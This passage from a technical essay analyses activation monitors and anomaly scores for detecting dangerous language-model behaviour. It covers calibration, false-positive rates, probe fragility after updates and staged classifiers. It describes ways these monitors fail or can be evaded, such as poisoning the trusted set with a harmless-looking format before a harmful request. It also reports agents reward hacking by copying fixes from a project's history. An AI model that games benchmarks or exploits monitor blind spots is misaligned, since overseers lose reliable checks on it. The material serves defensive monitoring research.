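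This works because a harmless conversation of the same kind as the other 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of being among the top five. The conversations have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of seeing those scores. If they are, a harmless conversation has at most a probability α of getting a p-value of α or lower. The score can have any distribution, so the activations don't need to be Gaussian. Researchers often use these p-values to detect outliers, but the p-values are equally valid for a probe's output.

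The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so an operator needs at least 99,999 harmless conversations before any alarm can occur at α = 0.00001. This is a third of the number needed to certify a threshold, because the guarantee is weaker and limits only the average FPR over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With 99,999 conversations, there is a 37% chance that the operator's sample gives an FPR above one in 100,000.

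Two common practices break the guarantee. If an operator calculates p-values from the same conversations used to fit the mean and covariance, there will be too many alarms, because D² is lower on those conversations than on new ones. Choosing the layer with the fewest alarms on the calibration conversations has a similar effect. Exchangeability also fails whenever live traffic changes. A p-value of 0.00001 then means the conversation would have been unusual in the old traffic, even if thousands like it now arrive every day.

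The guarantee also doesn't cover recall. If an operator replaced the monitor's scores with random numbers, the p-values would still limit the false-positive rate correctly.

### An audit of thresholds in practice

Gao's audit of October 2026 tested whether thresholds set this carefully work on new data. Most of it concerned AgentDojo, a test in which a language model uses tools such as Slack and one tool's output contains an attacker's instructions. The monitors read Qwen2.5-7B's activations just after it received those instructions and predicted whether it would carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless run raised an alarm.

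Gao set thresholds to keep the FPR below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them once to test data. The table also includes two easier tasks: recognising high-stakes conversations and predicting whether a model would refuse a request.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | Recall, 5% setting | Actual FPR | Recall, 10% setting | Actual FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High stakes, activations and text | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
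| Refusals, activations and text | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, activations and text | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

At the 5% setting, the AgentDojo monitor with the highest AUROC, which averaged activations over the whole request, caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. (Its AUROC is for individual attempts, while the other figures are for whole cases.) The threshold was strict partly because Gao had only 100 harmless calibration cases. With so few, 95% confidence requires setting the threshold at the second-highest score, so two harmless cases with unusually high scores could push the threshold above the score of every dangerous case.

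The thresholds meant to keep the FPR at or below 10% failed differently, by exceeding that limit. The last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (19%) and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets contained different user tasks from the same benchmark, and this difference seems to have been enough to make the limit unreliable. A monitor that used only text also had an FPR of 20%, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

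The overall false alarm rate can also be much lower than the rate for a particular kind of case. At the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14.3% of those involving Slack.

Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. At the 5% setting, adding activations to a text monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% on high-stakes conversations. The AgentDojo results also rest on only 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, short of the planned minimum of 40. Catching none of them is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%.

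In another test, where the model operated business software through a web browser, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration. Certifying even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate takes 29, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao did not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

All these monitors had named targets, and the limits they aimed for were 5,000 to 10,000 times looser than one in 100,000.

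Training a monitor for a strict threshold may improve its recall there, but the method isn't reliable yet. In the audit, Gao trained a refusal monitor to rank cases well at FPRs below 10%. Recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms, though AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. The same approach at 5% lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

### When the model changes

A certified threshold applies to one version of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information and refusals, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes.

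The results depended on the type of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least fragile.

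Checking only AUROC could miss much of the damage. Across all updates, the high-stakes probes' AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but their recall at a 1% FPR fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. For the harmful-request probes, the median falls were 0.024 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in recall.

Duan found that fine-tuning usually preserved the information but moved it to a different direction in the activations. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 damaged probes.

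Duan tested only probes, but the Gaussian model suggests that an update moving every activation by 5 standard deviations in some direction would raise the FPR of the anomaly score D² from 1% to 2%, or from 10 million false alarms a day to 20 million. A shift of 21 standard deviations would make the monitor flag 99% of all traffic. Either shift would barely change a probe's score unless the shift lay along the probe's direction.

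To repair an anomaly monitor after fine-tuning, the operator runs the trusted conversations through the updated model and calculates a new mean and covariance. This requires no labels, but any harmful behavior that fine-tuning has introduced into those conversations will then count as normal.

After a model update, the old certificate no longer applies to either design. The operator has to score another 300,000 harmless conversations from the updated model, which is only 0.03% of a day's traffic.

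### New kinds of harmless traffic

Anomaly scoring also has a problem of its own at this scale. Suppose a share ν of harmless traffic is of a kind that the trusted set doesn't contain. If the monitor flags a share f of the old kinds and g of the new kind, its overall false-positive rate is

(1 − ν)f + νg

Suppose ν is 0.1%, g is close to 1 and the operator has certified f at one in 100,000. Old traffic produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, and new traffic produces about a million. Lowering f to zero would remove only the 10,000. Even if old traffic raised no alarms, a team that can review 10,000 conversations a day could keep up only if new kinds made up less than one conversation in 100,000.

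A value of g close to 1 is realistic, since the anomaly monitor in MOOD flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations.

In the Gaussian model, a new kind of conversation raises false alarms far more for D² than for a probe. Suppose it shifts activations by 21 in a random direction, and both monitors have an FPR of one in 100,000 on old traffic. Of a million new conversations, D² flags about 670,000. Along the probe's direction, the shift is typically only 21/64, or about 0.33. If that moves scores towards the threshold, the probe flags about 40 of the million, compared with 10 without the shift.

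Probes can also raise false alarms on new traffic. One monitor that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini flagged 82% of harmless long prompts after training on short ones. But a probe has this problem only when the new traffic resembles its target in some way.

Nobody seems to have published the share of a large service's traffic that would be new to an anomaly monitor, but there are signs that usage keeps changing. TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes growth across regions and languages. These figures don't give a value for ν, because a task that is new to one user may be familiar to the service as a whole, but they make it unlikely that a trusted set will stay representative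 for long.

### Reviewing kinds instead of conversations

If a new kind of conversation raises a million alarms, the operator can group alarms with similar activations and have people read a few from each group. If they find a group harmless, the operator can add examples of it to the trusted set. The amount of review then depends mainly on how many new kinds of conversation appear.

Axelsson's calculation already grouped records in a simple way, counting the ten log records that an intrusion affects as one event. Suppose a million alarms fall into 200 groups and reviewers read 20 conversations from each. That takes 4,000 reviews, well within the team's capacity. But if the million alarms fall into 500,000 groups of two, grouping hardly helps.

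A small sample also can't show that a whole group is harmless. The formula for certifying a threshold applies here too, with α as the share of the group that is dangerous. If all 20 sampled conversations are harmless, the reviewers can be 95% confident only that less than 14% of the group is dangerous. To get that bound below 1%, they would have to read 299 conversations per group, or about 60,000 for all 200 groups. If one conversation in a group of 5,000 is dangerous, a sample of 20 has a 0.4% chance of including it. Grouping therefore works best when conversations with similar activations are similarly dangerous, and it is likely to miss a dangerous conversation whose activations resemble those of thousands of harmless ones.

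Adding a few examples to the trusted set may not stop all the alarms. If a service had a million Swahili conversations a day, the 7.6% false-positive rate that remained in MOOD after such a repair would still produce 76,000 false alarms a day. The operator would have to add more examples or keep matching new alarms to groups that reviewers had already cleared.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

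The operator can estimate in advance how much traffic will be of unseen kinds, using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The operator sorts a random sample of N conversations into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. If there are n₁ of these, the Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next conversation is of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ / N

We can see why by removing one conversation from the sample and treating it as the next to arrive. Its kind is unseen exactly when no other conversation in the sample shares it, which is true of n₁ of the N conversations.

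For example, if 300 kinds of conversation appear once each in a sample of 100,000 conversations, about 0.3% of new conversations will be of unseen kinds. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that is 3 million a day. A larger sample lowers this share, though perhaps slowly. If doubling the sample to 200,000 increases the number of kinds seen once to 500, the estimate falls only to 0.25%.

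The amount of review work depends on how many new kinds appear as well as how much traffic they account for. Good and George Toulmin extended the method to estimate how many new kinds a second sample of the same size will contain. Their estimate is the number of kinds seen once in the first sample, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on.

Both estimates depend on how finely the operator divides conversations into kinds. If all Swahili conversations count as one kind, n₁ will be much lower than if Swahili jokes and Swahili recipes count separately. The division should match what the anomaly score treats as different. The operator can check this by adding one kind to the trusted set and seeing whether alarms about another stop. The estimates also assume that future traffic has the same mix as the sample, so they don't account for a new product feature or a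 sudden rise in users from another country.

The size of the trusted set limits how low a rate the operator can measure. With 40,000 conversations, the smallest estimate above zero is one in 40,000, or 25,000 conversations a day, more than twice what the review team can handle. To estimate a rate of one in 100,000 from ten kinds that each appear once, the operator would have to sort a million conversations.

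## Can anomaly scores and predefined summaries be combined?

An operator who can't review every anomaly, and doesn't want to rely entirely on a list of named harms, can use both designs. The simplest way is to add the two scores, as Feng and colleagues did, but then a guard model that assigns a conversation a high probability of being safe can cancel a high anomaly score. Other combinations avoid this problem but depend on their own assumptions about what an unforeseen danger looks like.

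### Distance to harmless and harmful examples

Contrastive scoring measures how far a new activation is from known harmless examples and subtracts its distance from known harmful ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) proposes this for models that process both images and text. It argues that a detector fitted only to harmless examples can't distinguish an attack from an unfamiliar but harmless request.

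The researchers showed this with JailDAM, the jailbreak detector that uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They fitted it to harmless questions about general images and tested it on similar questions and on attacks. They then added two kinds of harmless input that it had not been fitted to: instructions without images and questions about medical images.

| Harmless inputs in the test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
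|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar only | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Familiar and unfamiliar | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

Precision would have fallen somewhat anyway, because the second test contained more harmless inputs. But AUROC also fell, and it doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless to dangerous cases. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so the medical questions looked slightly more anomalous than the attacks. JailDAM reads features from a separate model called CLIP, so this isn't a direct test of activation monitoring. However, the Swahili conversations caused the same problem for a monitor that does read activations.

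The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on malicious inputs and scored each new input by the difference between the two errors. On a harder benchmark, this raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. Their main method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), uses the protected model's own activations. It takes the last token's activation at a middle layer and reduces it from about 4,096 numbers to 256 with a small network trained to separate harmless from malicious prompts. One version then calculates

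score = Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmless group − Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmful group

On the model LLaVA, this version had an AUROC of 0.986 and caught 97.2% of attacks, including some of a type withheld from training. It also flagged 15.2% of harmless prompts. The researchers expect recall to stay high at a stricter threshold because the AUROC is high, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this.

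The contrast reduces false alarms by ignoring some kinds of novelty, which also makes the score depend on known harms. Suppose again that harmless activations average (0, 0), a named harm averages (3, 0), and each coordinate has independent noise of variance 1. A monitor that flags activations closer to the named harm's average than to the harmless average raises an alarm whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1.5. It catches 93% of the named harm and flags 7% of harmless conversations.

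Now suppose that harmless conversations in a new language average (0, 5). An anomaly score would flag nearly all of them, but the contrastive monitor still flags only 7%, because the second coordinate changes both distances equally. For the same reason, the monitor would miss 93% of conversations involving an unforeseen harm if they also averaged (0, 5). In this simple case, the contrastive monitor is a linear probe that ignores the second coordinate.

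RCS failed in this way on attacks spread over several turns, in which each request seems harmless but the requests become increasingly malicious. Neither version could detect these attacks without examples of them, but detection improved dramatically with five to ten examples in the training data. The researchers attribute this to the attacks varying in only a few directions, so that a few examples are enough to locate them. This result is more encouraging than the one from the Gaussian model, where ten examples of a modest shift gave a recall of only 13%, but somebody still has to find the first few attacks.

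### What the summary leaves out

Residual monitoring keeps the predefined summary and adds an anomaly score for whatever the summary fails to explain. Engineers in industrial process control have long used two statistics this way. They apply principal component analysis to sensor readings from normal operation and keep the components with the most variance. Hotelling's T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance within those components. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared distance between a reading and its reconstruction from those components. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes the two as complementary and most efficient when used together.

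Suppose a plant records the speed of a pump and the flow through a pipe, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The engineer keeps only the component in which speed and flow rise together, which has a variance of 1.8. The other component has a variance of 0.2. To limit false alarms to 1% overall, the engineer can allow each statistic about 0.5%, using a correction that *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* (2022) recommends. The alarm limits are then about 7.9 for T² and 1.6 for SPE.

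| Speed and flow, relative to average | T² | SPE | Alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 0 | None |
| (3, 3) | 10 | 0 | T² |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | SPE |

In the second row, the pump is running unusually hard but the flow has increased as expected. In the third, the pump is running faster than average while the flow is below average, perhaps because of a blockage.

The two statistics can also help people investigate an alarm. The monitor in *OperAItor* (2026), a system for operating chemical plants with AI agents, computes both statistics on 42 features and ranks the features by their contribution. It confirms a fault only if at least one statistic stays above its limit for three consecutive samples.

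An engineer could apply the idea to activations by using a probe for the named harm and calculating D² over all the directions the probe doesn't use. The table compares this combined monitor with each method alone in the Gaussian model with 4,096 dimensions. The total FPR is 1% in every row, and the combined monitor splits it equally between its two scores.

| Monitor | Named harm, shift of 5 | Unforeseen harm, shift of 5 | Unforeseen harm, shift of 21 |
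|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe alone | 99.6% | 1% | 1% |
| D² alone | 2.0% | 2.0% | 99% |
| Probe, with D² on the rest | 99.2% | 1.6% | 98% |

The unforeseen harms here are orthogonal to the probe's direction. The combined monitor keeps nearly all of the probe's recall on the named harm and nearly all of D²'s recall on the large unforeseen shift. A high score on either one triggers an alarm, so a low probe score can't suppress an alarm from D². But the combined monitor is no better than D² at detecting small unforeseen shifts, and it would also flag 98% of harmless conversations with a shift of 21.

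D² detects small shifts better when it covers fewer directions, so the more of the activation a summary explains, the more sensitive D² is to small shifts in the rest. This is a reason to consider sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction error corresponds to SPE. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, notes that principal component analysis gives the lowest reconstruction error if the autoencoder is linear.

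*Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) monitors network traffic on the usual assumption that anomalies have large reconstruction errors, but such errors may not reveal danger in a language model. If the autoencoder was trained on text that includes harmful material, it may reconstruct harmful activations accurately. A large error can also come from ordinary complexity. Some sparse autoencoders, including the one in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), keep only the k most active features. If k is 2 and an activation consists of five familiar features of equal strength at right angles, the autoencoder leaves out three of them. JailDAM's autoencoder, which is not sparse, had larger errors on harmless medical questions than on attacks.

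### Screening in stages

Operators can run a check that uses little compute on all traffic, then apply a more accurate one to whatever looks suspicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind at Anthropic. It looks for attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system calculates

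final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the system on production traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

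| System | Compute, relative to previous generation | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Traffic flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and probably reliable. The improvement in security is less certain, because testers found only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average and had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

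Staging improves recall because the first check can use a much looser threshold than a monitor that blocks conversations or sends them directly to people. In the Gaussian model, a monitor with 45% recall at a 1% FPR has about 73% recall at a 5.5% FPR. Anthropic's first stage is a trained probe, and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini also have a named target, so neither system shows how well an anomaly score would work as a first stage.

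Suppose an operator handles a billion harmless exchanges a day and uses an anomaly score as a first stage, which flags 5.5% of them and 73% of dangerous exchanges. The second stage, a classifier trained on named harms, passes 90% of the flagged exchanges with harms it recognises to human reviewers. The reviewers can handle about 10,000 cases a day, so the classifier passes on only one in 5,500 of the flagged harmless exchanges. The table shows what happens to 1,000 exchanges with a harm the classifier recognises and 1,000 with an unforeseen harm that it can't distinguish from harmless exchanges.

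| | Total per day | Flagged by anomaly score | Sent to reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm the classifier recognises | 1,000 | 730 | 657 |
| Unforeseen harm | 1,000 | 730 | 0.13 |
| Harmless | 1 billion | 55 million | 10,000 |

The anomaly score flags 730 cases of the unforeseen harm, but the classifier filters out almost all of them, and reviewers see about one a week. The classifier reduces the workload, but the remaining alarms are no more likely to be cases of this harm, since there is one case for every 75,000 harmless exchanges both before and after the second stage. The operator would catch about as many of these cases by sending reviewers 10,000 of the anomaly score's alarms at random.

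A more general second stage, such as a capable language model asked to look for anything suspicious, might do better, but it can also miss misbehaviour. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an AI agent that was supposed to fix a software fault but looked through the project's history and found the correct fix there. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, called this a routine step in an investigation, and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. The researchers say operators can't assume that a judge will catch kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't been told about, though they don't claim that such judges will always be unreliable.

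The operator could also give the anomaly score some weight in the final decision, as Anthropic does with its probe score. The second stage would then be less likely to dismiss a very unusual case, but reviewers would also see more unusual cases that are harmless.

### Comparing groups of runs

Reviewers are more likely to find an unforeseen problem if they can see patterns across many cases. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, looks for behaviour that is more common in one set of runs than in others. It analyses agents' actions, such as the commands they run, rather than their activations.

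A language model first summarises each action in general terms, so that two agents searching different projects for a function get similar descriptions. An embedding model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, and the tool arranges them on a two-dimensional map. For each group of runs, it then calculates

difference at a point = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

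The groups might be different models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks. A person examines actions from areas where the difference between the groups is high and decides whether those actions are a problem.

When the researchers compared models on Commit0, a programming benchmark, one model had an unusual cluster of actions that read the project's history. The benchmark had removed code for the models to rewrite, but the history still contained the original. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

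The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to examine, on average, to find the first confirmed exploit. They compared Hodoscope with random order and with an outlier detector that ranked actions by how badly they fit clusters of the other groups' actions.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Outlier detector | 4 | 20 | 87 |
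| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope needed 6 to 23 times fewer reviews than random order. The outlier detector did worse even though the researchers used known exploits to choose its best settings, which an operator couldn't do. They suggest it did worse because it can't distinguish one-off oddities from a pattern that many runs share. Hodoscope looks for actions that are common within one group and rare elsewhere.

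Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster. The exploits made up 1.1% of the relevant actions on ImpossibleBench and 2.0% on SWE-bench, so these tests give little evidence of whether the method would catch dangers that occur once in a million conversations. The method also loses much of its advantage when misbehaviour is equally common in every group. For example, if all the models in a comparison flatter their users equally often, flattery won't stand out.

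An engineer could use the same calculation on activations, but two models' activations aren't directly comparable because the models don't share a set of directions. Comparing one model's activations across periods or types of user would avoid this problem, though new topics would probably account for many of the differences.

### Learning from reviewed alarms

Once reviewers understand an anomaly, the operator can use it to improve the monitor. The operator can use an anomaly confirmed as dangerous to train a probe or a guard model, and can add a harmless one to the trusted set.

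Zhong and colleagues tested the first of these by adding six examples of cheating, found with Hodoscope, to the instructions for language-model judges. AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1. But for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, it fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and recall at a 5% FPR fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made GPT-5.4-mini focus on particular forms of cheating instead of using its own broader reasoning.

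*AdaptiveGuard* describes a guard model that updates itself by training on any prompt whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold. The model is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, it identified about 95% of the attacks as unfamiliar. The reported precision implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the researchers had chosen a threshold that flagged only 1% of its training prompts. The attacks were also somewhat similar to its training data, which had included 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar inputs.

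The guard needed a median of only two prompts to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of attack, and its performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed. But the researchers used only the 992 jailbreaks that the system had already identified correctly. They didn't test what happens when a harmless but unfamiliar prompt triggers an update, and they don't mention having a person check the prompt first. If only one in 75,000 anomalies is a real attack, as in the staged example, treating every anomaly as an attack would almost always teach the guard to block something harmless. Two harmless prompts in Swahili, for example, might be enough to make it start blocking other prompts in Swahili.

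The researchers developed AdaptiveGuard with Transurban, a toll-road company that uses a language model for customer service, but tested it on a simulated series of attacks rather than live traffic. The system can't learn from attacks that the distance score misses, because they don't trigger an update.

Adding reviewed cases to the trusted set carries the opposite risk, that the monitor will start treating a danger as normal. This could happen if reviewers clear a group of conversations without noticing a dangerous one, or if the operator regularly refits the monitor to recent traffic that raised no alarm. In MOOD, 20 Swahili conversations stopped most of the Swahili alarms, and a few harmful examples can hide later cases in the same way. The table shows this effect in the Gaussian model for a harm with a shift of 21, at a 1% FPR.

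| Share of trusted set with the harm | Recall of D² |
|---:|---:|
| None | 99% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% |

A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would hardly affect a large random sample of traffic. The danger is greater for habits that are already widespread, such as flattery, and for examples the operator adds deliberately. An attacker could also send many harmless requests in a strange format until the operator adds the format to the trusted set, then use it for a harmful request.

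A probe for a named harm isn't affected in the same way, because its score doesn't depend on how common a pattern is in the trusted set. But it can learn a similar mistake if the operator trains it on a dangerous conversation that reviewers labeled harmless. Keeping the original trusted set and rescoring old traffic whenever someone discovers a new harm would help the operator find cases that reviewers had cleared.
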